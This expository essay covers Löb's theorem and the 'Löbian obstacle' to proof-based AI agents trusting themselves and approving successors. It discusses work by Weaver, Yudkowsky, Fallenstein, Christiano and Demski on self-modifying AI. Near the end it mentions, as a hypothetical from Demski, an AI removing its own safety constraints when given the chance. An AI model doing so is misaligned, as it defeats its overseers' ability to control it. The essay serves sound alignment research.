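Löb's proof relies heavily on the agent believing that it believes things, so an agent might keep its trust in itself and give up some of these beliefs about its own beliefs instead. The preprint *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) tries this. The idea is reasonable, at least for people. The navigator who never noticed that she was assuming her chart was in metres had a belief without believing that she had it.

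Ahrenbach works with logics in which K stands for "the agent knows that" and B for "the agent believes that". S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, contains the truth axiom, Kφ → φ, and implies positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has positive introspection for B and an axiom that rules out believing a contradiction, but it has no truth axiom. In both logics the agent knows, or believes, every theorem and everything that follows from what it already knows or believes.

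These logics meet all the conditions for Löb's theorem except self-reference. Ahrenbach argues that people can reason about self-referential sentences and that advanced artificial agents will be able to, so a logic for such agents has to include these sentences. When they are added, the S5 agent knows everything and the KD45 agent believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach makes the same objection to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's S4, a logic of knowledge, and to a logic of Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief.

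All four charges depend on the added sentences. Without them the logics are consistent. For example, an agent who knows and believes exactly what is true satisfies all the axioms, and she believes no contradictions because none are true. The original logics have no formula that is true if and only if this agent does not know it. If we added such a sentence ψ, it would have to be true if and only if it is not true, because she knows exactly what is true.

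Perlis had already argued in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* (1986) that logics with operators like K and B are no safer than theories that treat belief as a property of sentences, once both contain self-reference. He added that remedies exist even then.

It is not clear that a logic of human belief must contain these sentences. Ahrenbach notes that many logicians already add a circular notion, common knowledge, where φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. This circularity is harmless, because the all-knowing agent satisfies it if we count φ as common knowledge whenever φ is true. Trouble comes from sentences that are true if the agent does *not* know them, and common knowledge doesn't provide any. Understanding a sentence also doesn't commit anyone to the equivalence that Löb's proof needs. Smullyan's visitor, for example, understands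 the native but can still doubt the rules of the island. Ahrenbach's worry is more serious for an agent that stores its beliefs as sentences and can do arithmetic with their codes, because for that agent the equivalence is a theorem.

Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection. In the first, the agent believes φ only if she does not also believe that she fails to know it:

Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ

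Ahrenbach calls this Reasonable Belief. He rejects a stronger axiom, Bφ → BKφ, by which the agent would take all her beliefs to be knowledge, partly because it would restore positive introspection. The second logic has a weaker axiom, by which the agent believes φ only if she does not *know* that she fails to know it. Both logics keep the truth axiom for knowledge and the rule that the agent knows every theorem.

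These last two are enough to cause trouble by themselves. The truth axiom is a theorem, so the agent knows of each φ that if she knows it, it is true. That is the conceited reasoner's belief, applied to knowledge, and his downfall did not require positive introspection. Let κ be "I do not know this sentence". Then:

1. κ ↔ ¬Kκ. (By self-reference.)
2. Kκ → κ. (The truth axiom.)
3. ¬Kκ. (If she knew κ, it would be true by line 2, and then by line 1 she would not know it.)
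4. κ. (From lines 1 and 3.)
5. Kκ. (Line 4 is a theorem, so she knows it.)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Philosophers call a close relative of this argument the paradox of the knower. Ahrenbach's logics escape Löb's theorem, but adding the sentences that he says a logic for human-like agents must have makes them inconsistent. The argument doesn't work for belief alone, because B has no truth axiom. But an agent with only B lacks the general trust in its beliefs that giving up introspection was supposed to save.

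An agent that acts on proofs couldn't take this route anyway. If it knows enough arithmetic to check proofs in the ordinary sense, it can prove □α → □□α, whether or not its designer wants it to.

### What the agent can still think of itself

A consistent agent of this kind therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. But this doesn't mean it believes its proofs are unreliable. A sound system never proves that it proves a falsehood, so Peano Arithmetic, if it is sound, can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency.

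It would also be a mistake for the agent to believe, out of caution, that it is inconsistent. Smullyan points out that a reasoner who believes himself inconsistent always has at least one false belief. If he is consistent, his belief that he is inconsistent is false, and if he is inconsistent, he believes a contradiction, which is false.

Smullyan argues that we can prove arithmetic consistent, just not within arithmetic. L′, for instance, proves the consistency of L. He is responding to the mathematician André Weil's joke that God exists because arithmetic is consistent and the Devil exists because we can't prove it. Smullyan also doubts that a proof from within would be worth having. Relying on one would be like trusting a man because he says he always tells the truth, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

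Among systems that meet Löb's conditions, only inconsistent ones can prove their own soundness. The lack of such a proof therefore gives the agent no reason to trust its deduction engine less.

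## Why keeping one's own reasoning is a different decision from acting on it

An agent that can't prove that its deduction engine is sound can still use it to set registers. But the agent in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* also has to decide whether to keep the engine or replace it with the pseudo-random evaluator, which uses less energy. A reader argued in the comments that this choice is the same sort of decision as any other.

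### The two boxes

The reader assumed that the agent deduces the result of each option and takes the best one. When the agent considers the swap, it deduces that the evaluator would make its later decisions pseudo-random. Such decisions almost never give the best result, so the agent keeps the engine. On this view, the agent trusts itself by using the engine to predict what would happen without the engine, and it needs no theorem about its own consistency.

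The post's author replied with an example. An agent must open one of two boxes. Its engine deduces that box A holds a nickel and that opening box B is fatal, so it opens A. But suppose the agent had first considered whether to use its engine for such choices or to guess and save the energy. The author thought that to find the engine useful, it would have to accept a sentence like this:

if my engine concludes that A is better than B, then A is better than B

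This has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, an engine that proves it also proves that A is better than B, whatever the boxes contain.

The reader still couldn't see why the agent may simply deduce consequences when choosing between A and B, but must first prove that deduction is useful when choosing between deducing and guessing. The agent seemed to have two decision procedures and nothing to determine which one it uses.

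This is a strong objection. The rule "do b once you have proved that b reaches the goal" applies to any act, and deducing and guessing are both acts. With the descriptions of the boxes in front of it, the agent can reason as follows:

1. Given these descriptions, my engine concludes that A is better. (By running the engine.)
2. If I deduce, I open A. (From line 1 and my own code.)
3. A holds a nickel. (From the descriptions.)
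4. If I deduce, I get a nickel. (From lines 2 and 3.)
5. Given the same question, the evaluator picks B. (By running the evaluator.)
6. If I guess, I die. (From line 5 and the descriptions.)

The agent gets line 3 from the descriptions, just as the register agent got its sums from arithmetic. It doesn't infer that A holds a nickel from the fact that its engine outputs that claim. So the reader is right about this case, and the agent can choose to deduce without any belief about its reliability.

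However, the agent has now spent the energy it was wondering whether to save. If the evaluator had picked A, the agent could have guessed and still got the nickel, because it would already know that the guess was right. The agent has to do the deduction before the reader's method can show that it is worthwhile.

### Boxes that arrive tomorrow

Now suppose that a courier will bring two new boxes tomorrow, and the agent must decide tonight whether to keep its engine. It can prove from its own code that it will open a box only if the engine proves that the box is safe. But it hasn't seen the descriptions that will come with the boxes, so it can't work out the contents itself. To conclude that any box it opens will be safe, it must assume that what the engine proves is true.

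The agent may still be able to prove that guessing is bad, for example by running the evaluator on made-up descriptions and seeing it choose fatal boxes. But to prove that deducing is better, it also needs to know how well deducing will go.

In some cases the agent can find out without trusting its engine in general. If the courier stocks only ten pairs of boxes, the agent can work through all ten tonight. But if a description has thirty yes-or-no answers, more than a billion are possible, and checking them all would defeat the purpose of saving energy. The agent may also be able to prove that a simpler method works in every case, as it can by induction for a routine that adds long numbers. The difficulty arises when the method is as powerful as the reasoning the agent would use to check it.

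People who build capable reasoners are often in the position of the agent waiting for the courier. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know what moves it would make. If they had been able to work out its moves, they could have played as well as it did. According to *Vingean reflection*, an article named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, they relied on the more abstract belief that the machine was trying to win and was good at it. They were justified in believing this because they knew how it searched through possible games.

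The Vingean principle is that an agent must usually approve a reasoner at least as capable as itself without knowing what that reasoner will conclude. One example is the case discussed earlier from Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015), in which agents build more intelligent versions of themselves. In formal work, the principle means that an agent may refer to its successor's acts only in general statements, such as "for every act b, if my successor does b, then the goal is reached".

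The agent can use the same decision procedure for both decisions. Once it has the engine's results, it can use them as premises, but if it must commit itself before then, it needs a premise about results it hasn't seen. The obvious candidate is that the engine's conclusions are true.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff formalized this problem. In their model, a parent agent considers building a successor. Both reason with the same system T and follow the register agent's rule, which allows an act b only after a proof of b → G. For simplicity, suppose that the goal G is that nobody gets hurt, and that doing nothing hurts nobody. The parent then only has to consider what the successor might do.

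Building the successor is itself an act, so the parent needs a proof that it reaches the goal. The natural proof goes like this:

1. The successor does b only if it has proved b → G. (From the successor's code.)
2. So if the successor does b, then □(b → G).
3. □(b → G) → (b → G). (The parent's trust in the successor's proofs.)
4. So if the successor does b, then G. (From lines 2 and 3.)

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the code, without predicting any particular act. Line 3 belongs to the soundness schema for T, the system the parent uses. By Löb's theorem, if the parent proves line 3 for some act b, it also proves that b reaches the goal. It needs line 3 for every act the successor might perform, so it would have to prove that all of them reach the goal. If T is sound, the parent can prove this only if it is true, and then the successor could pick among these acts at random and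 still reach the goal.

This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent running on a faster processor. The problem, roughly as Yudkowsky puts it in his forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, is that mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems.

The parent can therefore approve a successor that reasons with a weaker system. If the parent uses L′, which is L plus trust in L, and the successor uses L, line 3 is one of the parent's axioms. But the successor can't approve another agent that uses L. A parent that starts with L″ can build a successor that uses L′, which can build one that uses L. Yudkowsky compared this loss of strength to telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide.

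A weaker successor is not necessarily worse at ordinary tasks. An agent that uses L can solve the register puzzle just as well as one that uses L″, and may do so faster. But it cannot approve some further agents that the one using L″ can.

Starting with more axioms only postpones the problem. A parent with a hundred levels of trust can hand over a hundred times before a successor is left with only L. A parent that combines L, L′, L″ and all the later systems can give its first successor any finite number of levels, even a million, but that number falls with each handover.

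Could a cleverer choice of systems keep the chain going forever? Suppose there is an endless chain of systems, all containing basic arithmetic, in which each proves that the next is consistent. (Each must at least do this if it proves that the next is sound.) Suppose also that basic arithmetic can verify these facts about the chain. Let α be the sentence "every system in the chain is inconsistent". Then basic arithmetic can reason as follows:

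1. Suppose I prove α.
2. Every system in the chain contains my axioms, so every system proves α.
3. So every system proves that the next one is inconsistent.
4. But every system also proves that the next one is consistent.
5. So every system contradicts itself, which is what α says.

Basic arithmetic has proved "if basic arithmetic proves α, then α", so by Löb's theorem it proves α. Every system in the chain then proves α too, and by lines 3 to 5, every system is inconsistent. So if the agents are consistent, the chain has to end. A theorem credited to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay extends this to any chain of such systems that a computer program could list, even if basic arithmetic can't verify how the chain works.

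### When the agent can approve neither option

The agent may still keep its engine even if it cannot prove that it should. If it acts only on proofs, it also needs a proof before it replaces the engine, and it has no proof that the evaluator will choose safe boxes. With neither proof, it does whatever its program specifies as the default.

If the default is to leave everything as it is, the agent keeps its reasoning engine, though it has never concluded that the engine is worth keeping. If the engine instead runs on a licence that expires at midnight unless renewed, the agent loses it, because renewing is an act that needs a proof and the agent has none. The agent's beliefs are the same in both cases, so the designer has in effect decided for it by choosing the default.

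An agent whose default is to do nothing also treats itself differently from its copies. It will keep running its own code, because that requires no decision, but it will refuse to build another machine that runs the same code.

Some agents have no default and always compare their options. Suppose such an agent chooses the option with the best worst case. It values a nickel at 5 and death at −1,000, and running its engine uses energy worth 1. It can't rule out opening a fatal box whether it keeps the engine or guesses, so its worst case is −1,001 with the engine and −1,000 without it. It therefore replaces the engine with guessing to save one unit of energy, as the post's author feared. If it may also leave both boxes shut, which guarantees 0, it does that instead, and it never collects another nickel even if its engine would have been right every time. To do better, it has to consider how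 likely the engine is to be right.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, keeps its present code by default. It rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is better than continuing to search for others. The Löbian obstacle won't make such a machine discard its reasoning, but it may keep the machine from improving. Suppose a rewrite would speed up its search for proofs. The faster version would consider rewrites that the present version never reaches, and some of these might be harmful. The faster version would adopt only rewrites it had proved to be improvements, but the present version can't infer from this that they would be improvements. It might find another way to justify the speedup, so the obstacle doesn't show that a Gödel machine never improves itself.

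### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Researchers disagreed about this in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's forum post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013). Muehlhauser was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, and Yudkowsky worked on the problem there. The main critic was Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on verifying the behaviour of machines.

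Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own and one another's behaviour fairly reliably, whether or not they prove anything, and he asked why AI should be fundamentally different. He also doubted that the problem arises for real programs. No method can decide for every program whether it is safe, but engineers verify many useful programs, and a machine that rewrites itself can choose rewrites that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every way the world might move from one group to another, and check the resulting diagram completely. Alternatively, its designers could require a proof of safety for every rewrite.

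Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the obstacle, answered that MIRI's research starts from this last proposal. Steinhardt believed that such a machine would make only safe changes because any change with a proof of safety is safe. The machine couldn't apply the same reasoning to a successor that used its proof system. Fallenstein added that the problem has nothing to do with safe changes that lack a proof.

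Another commenter offered a test case. A robot bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. Whether the module would also veto replacing a slow sorting routine in the robot's code with a faster one depends on what has to be proved. Both routines put every list in the same order, which the robot can prove by induction. If speed makes no other difference, the robot can prove that the new program is as safe as the old one. But if the module itself relies on proofs, and the robot has to prove outright that the puppy will survive under the new program, the robot runs into the Löbian obstacle, because the new program contains the same module and the robot can't prove that the module's conclusions are true.

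Fallenstein was more concerned with changes that nobody can compare line by line. Suppose one AI builds a second, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. The people who build the first can't inspect the millionth, because a much more intelligent machine will design it on principles they don't understand. They can only argue that each machine builds only safe successors. The first AI is not much cleverer than they are, so it has to rely on the same kind of argument.

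To explain why the machine would need proofs when people manage without them, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become far more intelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting those values, a billion changes would produce about a thousand corruptions. Fallenstein knew of no way other than formal proof to be confident enough in most of these changes.

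Steinhardt thought that some form of reasoning might resemble human reasoning, avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem and still be safe enough. He also complained that MIRI had no concrete example of a system that ran into this obstacle. Fallenstein could offer simple mathematical models, but not a self-rewriting general AI, because nobody knew how to build one.

The researcher Paul Christiano partly agreed with both. In the same comments, he thought Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of one of his results, and he was content for a machine to form justified beliefs without proofs. But he noted that no known formal framework captured the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People seem to reason like this, so he thought something important was left to understand.

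Christiano later became more sceptical, arguing in his Arbital article that an agent doesn't need a special theory to approve a successor. The agent can estimate the value of having the successor as it would any other quantity, and if it estimates such things as well as people do, it will not be systematically wrong. He also thought it misleading to talk of billions of changes. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than thirteen times as efficient, and by then it can probably redo the earlier work better. An older version could also watch a newer one operate. Errors in related changes tend to occur together, so a million small changes do not carry a million independent risks.

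His point about numbers weakens the case against finite chains. If a machine needs only a few dozen major improvements, a parent with a hundred levels of trust has more than enough. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a forum post replying to Christiano, moves towards such a plan. People would build an agent that does mathematical philosophy as well as a human, and let it improve itself a few dozen times until it was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable. It would then devise and approve a more reliable framework for any further growth. But its levels of trust would not help it approve a framework that allows unlimited successors, so it would need another reason to trust that framework.

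Christiano's argument about estimation is less decisive, because it assumes that the agent already makes good estimates about its own reasoning. He accepts that it is unclear how an agent learns that any source is trustworthy, or how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence. He expects that researchers will have to answer these questions anyway to build an AI that reasons as well as a person.

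Requiring proofs for rewrites is still under consideration. The computer scientist Nada Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that advances in verification and language models make it worth revisiting programs that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification needs a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. This avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as people outside the system vouch for the proof checker. The obstacle returns if the system is allowed to replace the checker with an equally strong one and must itself justify the replacement.

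Abram Demski, who was still working on self-modifying agents in 2024, thinks an agent needs to trust itself if it is to avoid harmful self-modification. He considers this trust the hardest part to secure, so the work is mainly to find conditions that make it possible. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it and have to make sure it never gets that chance. They therefore have reason to want constraints that it would choose to keep, even if they never intend to let it rewrite itself. Demski also hopes that conditions under which one reasoner can trust another will help people work out when to trust an AI, though he says the theory is still far from giving practical advice. He has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks results about agents that maximise expected value can be strong enough, and that proving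 a whole system safe is a better aim than proving each of its acts safe.

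## Changing what licenses an act

An agent that acts on proofs can't prove that its proofs are right, but its designer can change what it needs to prove before it acts. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed such a change, which researchers discussed at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine that may perform some act once it has proved a sentence A. For the register agent, A could be "if I write 2 and 6, I reach the goal". Weaver describes four cases in which the machine seems to know enough to act but its rule doesn't allow it to.

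### Accepting a proof that there is a proof

In the first case, the agent builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system S the agent uses and sends a signal when it has proved A. The agent knows how the assistant works, so the signal allows it to prove □A. But its rule requires it to prove A, and by Löb's theorem it can't in general infer A from □A. It therefore has to fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

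The second case can arise without an assistant, because a short argument can show that a very long proof exists, for example by showing that a certain routine would print one. If the proof of A has more lines than the agent could ever write down, the agent knows that it could prove A but will never do so.

Weaver's first remedy is to let □A license whatever A licenses. The agent can then act on the assistant's signal and on the short argument that a long proof exists. If the assistant relied on an assistant of its own, the agent may only be able to prove □□A, so □□A should license the same acts, as should A preceded by any number of boxes.

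The designer has told the agent to treat □A and A alike when it acts, but the agent still can't prove □A → A, so it has not gained a belief in its own reliability. The wider rule is safe if S is sound, because S then proves □A only if it also proves A. In that case the rule licenses only what the narrow rule would eventually license, and just saves the agent work. For the agent that proves its own inconsistency, the wider rule would license anything.

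### What the wider rule misses

Suppose S is sound and the bookmaker's machine now prints every proof in S, one after another. This time the agent can sell the contract. It receives ten coins and must pay a hundred if the machine ever prints a proof of a contradiction. Its rule allows the sale once it has proved that no printout is such a proof. That would amount to proving that S is consistent, which the agent can't do. But it can reason like this about any printout, say number n:

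1. If printout n does not prove a contradiction, I can prove that it doesn't, by checking it.
2. If printout n does prove a contradiction, my system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that printout n doesn't prove a contradiction.
3. So for every n, I can prove that printout n does not prove a contradiction.

In Weaver's third case, based on an argument he found in the work of the logician Solomon Feferman, the agent has proved that every instance of a general claim is provable, but it can't prove the claim itself. The wider rule doesn't help, because it requires a proof that some single proof covers all the printouts, and the agent has shown only that each printout has its own proof.

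Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether S could be designed so that whenever it proves that every instance is provable, it also proves the general claim. Weaver answers no, because such a system would prove its own consistency from line 3.

The fourth case is a sentence of the form "A, or A is provable". The contract provides an example of this too. Let A be "no printout proves a contradiction". If A is false, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A. So the agent can prove

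A ∨ □A

where ∨ means "or". Either half would license the sale under the wider rule, but the agent can't prove either half, with any number of boxes in front of A. It doesn't sell.

Weaver thinks such a sentence should license the act, since A is true in either case. This argument is persuasive only if we already trust S. If only the second half were true, because S was inconsistent, the machine would print a contradiction and the agent would have to pay a hundred coins.

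Weaver shows that the agent can't simply ignore the boxes and treat any sentence as if it had none. S proves "if I can prove that I am consistent, then I can prove a contradiction". Without its references to proof, this becomes "if I am consistent, then a contradiction is true", which is equivalent to "I am inconsistent". The agent would then buy the contract instead of trying to sell it.

### Assertibility

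Weaver's main proposal adds a second notion next to provability. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this means a conclusive argument, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible". The central axiom, which Weaver calls capture, is

φ → ■φ

for every sentence φ. He leaves out the inference back, ■φ → φ, which he calls release. Release would vouch for every justification, including those that use release, and this is the kind of circle that made general self-trust fatal.

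Weaver can accept capture because the logic is intuitionistic, so to claim φ is roughly to claim a proof of φ. Anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one, and so can also show that φ is assertible. That there could be truths nobody can justify is therefore not an objection to capture. This logic doesn't assume "φ or not φ" for sentences that contain ■.

Both omissions matter. Let λ be "this sentence is not assertible". If λ were true, it would be assertible, by capture, and not assertible, by its definition. So λ is false. With release, λ would be true if it were assertible, so since λ is false, it is not assertible. But then λ is true, which is a contradiction. If we instead assumed that λ either is or isn't assertible, we could derive that a contradiction is assertible. Without either assumption, the argument stops at "λ is false".

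The remaining axioms describe how ■ combines with the rest of the language. For example, if every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the claim, and if "φ or ψ" is assertible, then φ is assertible or ψ is. Weaver adds all this to S, along with an axiom that the basic axioms of the new system are assertible. He proves two main theorems about the resulting system, S⁺.

- S⁺ proves the single sentence "everything S⁺ proves is assertible". It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.
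- If S is sound, S⁺ proves no false sentence of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on.

The proof of the first theorem goes through a proof in S⁺ line by line. The axioms are assertible, and the rule of inference leads from assertible lines to assertible lines, so the last line is assertible too. Löb's theorem does not apply here, because it requires S⁺ to prove □φ → φ, and S⁺ proves only □φ → ■φ.

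The agent's new rule is that ■A licenses whatever A licenses. This settles all four cases:

1. If the agent proves □A, whether from an assistant's signal or from its own short argument, it can also prove ■A.
2. If it proves that every instance of a general claim is provable, it can prove that every instance is assertible, and therefore that the general claim is.
3. If it proves A ∨ □A, the first half gives ■A by capture and the second half gives ■A by the first theorem, so it can prove ■A.

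The agent can now sell the bookmaker's contract. The rule doesn't make it buy one, because "if I can prove that I am consistent, then I can prove a contradiction" doesn't let the agent infer that "if I am consistent, then a contradiction is true" is assertible.

But the agent still believes only that what it proves is assertible, not that it is true, and its rule makes it act as if assertible sentences were true. Its ability to prove that its conclusions are assertible doesn't show that its reasoning is good, since the first theorem holds whether or not S is sound. If S is the self-hating theory, S⁺ is still consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the new rule licenses every act. The designer's reason for adopting the rule has to be the second theorem, which assumes that S is sound.

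The rule also doesn't determine whether the agent should hand its decisions over to someone else. In the four cases, the agent judges whether it now has a licence for a particular act. A parent that builds a successor, like the agent waiting for the courier's boxes, has to approve judgements that haven't been made yet. Weaver suggests that the successor could only prove theorems, while the parent performs all the acts. Similarly, a machine that rewrites itself could be allowed to change only certain parts of its code.

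### The thesis advisor's theorem

Weaver's simpler rule, which accepts A with any number of boxes in front, has another limitation. Suppose the agent finds an automated prover that reasons as it does and displays each sentence it establishes, whether by a proof, a proof that there is a proof, or any longer series of this kind. If the prover displays A with the number of boxes, the agent can use A. If it displays only A, the agent knows that some number of boxes would work but not which number, so it can't act. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both objected that the agent still doesn't trust a system that reasons just like itself.

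Fallenstein then defended the agent's refusal with a story in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a forum post written on the first day of the workshop. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem. When asked for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who reasons in exactly the same system and states only what she has checked beyond doubt. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on back forever, because history in this world has no beginning. Everyone in the chain has made sure that the previous person reasons correctly. The young mathematician counts this as infinitely many proofs, although nobody has ever proved the theorem by reasoning about its subject matter.

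The chain could support any statement, including 0 = 1. Fallenstein concludes that reasoners may rely on one another only if something decreases with each step back, so that the chain must reach someone who proved the statement. If each mathematician trusts only systems weaker than her own, the strength of the system decreases. Under Weaver's rule, the system stays the same and the number of boxes decreases. An advisor who relies on a display showing the number 1,584 must pass the theorem on with at least 1,585, so following the numbers back eventually leads to the person who proved it, but this is no longer guaranteed if a prover hides its number.

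Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that such problems arise only in infinite worlds. But arithmetic can describe infinite worlds even if ours is finite, so a flawed principle of trust can still lead to a contradiction. If the mathematicians use a system that fully trusts itself, their story can be turned into a proof that the system is inconsistent.

The chain can also consist of a single agent at different times. One reader of the post imagined a program that stores "a proof of X exists" on a disk, forgets the proof and relies on the entry after a restart. It trusts Friday's entry because it knows that it is a careful reasoner, but it may have written that entry only because it trusted Thursday's. If each entry also recorded how many earlier entries it depended on, the program could tell that there had once been a proof.

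### A successor that uses the same system

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains a repair in which a number decreases at each handover but the agents all use the same system. They call it parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique in which one piece of code works for many types of data. The system has a name, κ, for a whole number that its axioms never specify, and its axioms of trust have the form

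□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1))

In words, if κ is greater than 0 and I can prove a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1. The symbol □ covers proofs that use these same axioms.

This trust is safe if the rest of the system is sound. When κ is 0, the axioms are trivially true, so everything the system proves about κ is true of 0. When κ is 1, the axioms require only that everything the system proves about κ is true of 0, which the previous step showed. The axioms are therefore true when κ is 1, which makes them true when κ is 2, and so on for every whole number.

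Now take a parent whose goal is that nobody gets hurt. Time passes in steps, and each agent may do b only if it has proved "if I do b, nobody gets hurt in the next κ steps, counting this one". The parent can approve a successor with the same rule:

1. The successor will do b only if it has proved that b hurts nobody in the κ steps from its own start. (From the successor's code.)
2. So if κ > 0, b hurts nobody in the κ − 1 steps from the successor's start. (By trust.)
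3. Building the successor takes one step and hurts nobody during that step.
4. So if κ > 0, nobody gets hurt in the next κ steps, counting this one. (From lines 2 and 3.)
5. If κ = 0, there are no steps in which anyone could get hurt.
6. So if I build the successor, nobody gets hurt in the next κ steps. (From lines 4 and 5.)

Line 6 is what the parent's rule requires. The successor can approve a third agent in the same way, and the chain can continue forever. An outsider can see that the chain is safe. Everything these agents prove about κ is true of every whole number, so nobody gets hurt no matter how many steps pass.

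None of the agents can prove even that κ is greater than 0. If one could, its trust axioms would give it □φ → φ for every φ that doesn't mention κ, including the contradiction, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. So each agent acts on a guarantee about "the next κ steps" without being able to prove that the guarantee covers any steps at all. Only the designer's argument, made from outside the agent's proof system, shows that the guarantee is worth having.

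The repair also works less well for goals that can't be divided by time step. Staying safe for κ steps can be split into staying safe for one step now and κ − 1 steps later, but finding a lost ring can't be split this way. For such a goal, the parent might accept a proof of "if κ is greater than 100, then b leads to the ring being found". Its successor would need to use 99 in place of 100, and the next agent 98, so the countdown ends after a fixed number of handovers.

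Weaver found the paper's constructions clever but odd, and proposed another that he admitted was also odd. In his, an agent acts once it has proved "if I do b, then it is assertible that it is assertible … that the goal is reached", with "it is assertible that" repeated a certain number of times. A parent that relies on its successor's proof gets one more repetition than the successor had. Weaver therefore gives the agents the numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. No sequence of whole numbers can decrease forever, but any single proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, so no contradiction follows.

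This works for any goal, but it gives up the safeguard in Fallenstein's story. If each agent can prove that the next one will act, then each has a licence to activate the next, and they could keep doing so forever without anyone looking for the ring.

### Soundness as a belief outside the logic

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers argues that no such machinery is necessary. The symbols of a formal system L mean nothing until something connects them to the agent's surroundings, and whether L is sound depends on this connection. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason correctly from those rules and still be wrong about what its opponent can do. According to Rogers, no system can prove that its symbols fit the world, so an agent's belief in its own soundness must lie outside its logic. An agent with this belief expects the conclusion of any proof in L to be true, whoever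 found the proof, so it can rely on another agent's proofs as it relies on its own. Rogers concludes that the Löbian obstacle disappears.

Abram Demski asked in the comments what the agent does with this belief. If it adds the belief to its axioms, it reasons with L′, and can approve agents that use L but not copies of itself. (Adding the belief makes the system inconsistent only if the belief also covers proofs that use it, contrary to what Rogers had thought.) If the agent doesn't add it, and everything it infers and does stays the same, the argument in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper still applies.

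Rogers replied that the agent's reasoning doesn't change, and that we only stop requiring it to prove its own soundness. Demski's argument is stronger. A belief that affects neither what the agent infers nor what it does can't help it decide. The parent's rule still requires a proof that building the successor reaches the goal, and dropping the requirement to prove soundness doesn't provide one.

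Later in the discussion, Rogers suggested how the belief could affect an agent's behaviour. Both agents may hold beliefs that go beyond L, but they accept only proofs in L, and an agent trusts another by relying on what it proves. If this means that the agent acts when it learns that a proof exists, its behaviour does change. But this is Weaver's first remedy, which helps with an assistant but not with a successor that acts by itself. To approve such a successor, the parent must conclude in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true, which it can do only if the successor uses a weaker system than its own.

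Another commenter proposed putting the successor inside a verifier that checks its proofs, and doing the same for the successor's successors. Like the proof checker in Amin's proposal, the verifier needs someone outside to vouch for it.

Rogers has a stronger point about where such beliefs come from. People start out fairly confident in their reasoning, without first proving it sound, and adjust when they find out where it fails. A chess program that saw its opponent castle could add the missing castling rule, or stop relying on its predictions in positions where castling is possible. Demski's objection doesn't apply to this kind of belief in one's own soundness, because it affects what the agent does. But the post gives no rule for how confident the agent should be, or how that confidence should affect a decision about a successor.

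Demski later conceded that he was wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. That seems right, since Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about itself but doesn't require trust to be a proof. But anyone who defines trust differently still has to explain how that trust leads the parent to build the successor.

### Acting on what follows if one is reliable

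An agent might also act on what would follow if its reasoning were reliable, without claiming that it is. A reader suggested this in the comments on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, Patrick LaVictoire's 2015 guide. The agent can't prove that its successor's decisions are reliable, but it may be able to prove that they are reliable *if its own are*. The reader asked whether that would be enough for all practical purposes.

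Another commenter warned against building such an agent. If the agent assumes that it is consistent, and "it" includes everything the agent deduces from this assumption, then its system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, such a system is inconsistent, so the agent could prove that any act was the best one. The commenter feared that even a looser version of the rule, without formal proofs, could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies.

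A third commenter thought the reader had meant a milder rule, under which the agent still reasons with L but does b once it has proved "if L is consistent, then b reaches the goal". This rule isn't contradictory if L is sound, because the assumption is about L and not about L with the assumption added. But a successor with the same rule also relies on the assumption, and the consistency of L doesn't guarantee that conclusions drawn from L together with this assumption are true. The Löbian obstacle therefore recurs one level up.

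The assumption is even more dangerous if it is about the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent facing the two boxes assumes that whatever it decides to do will reach its goal. It can then conclude that if it opens box B, it will reach its goal. It can conclude the same about every other act, so a rule that accepts conclusions drawn from this assumption would let the agent open the fatal box without reading its description.

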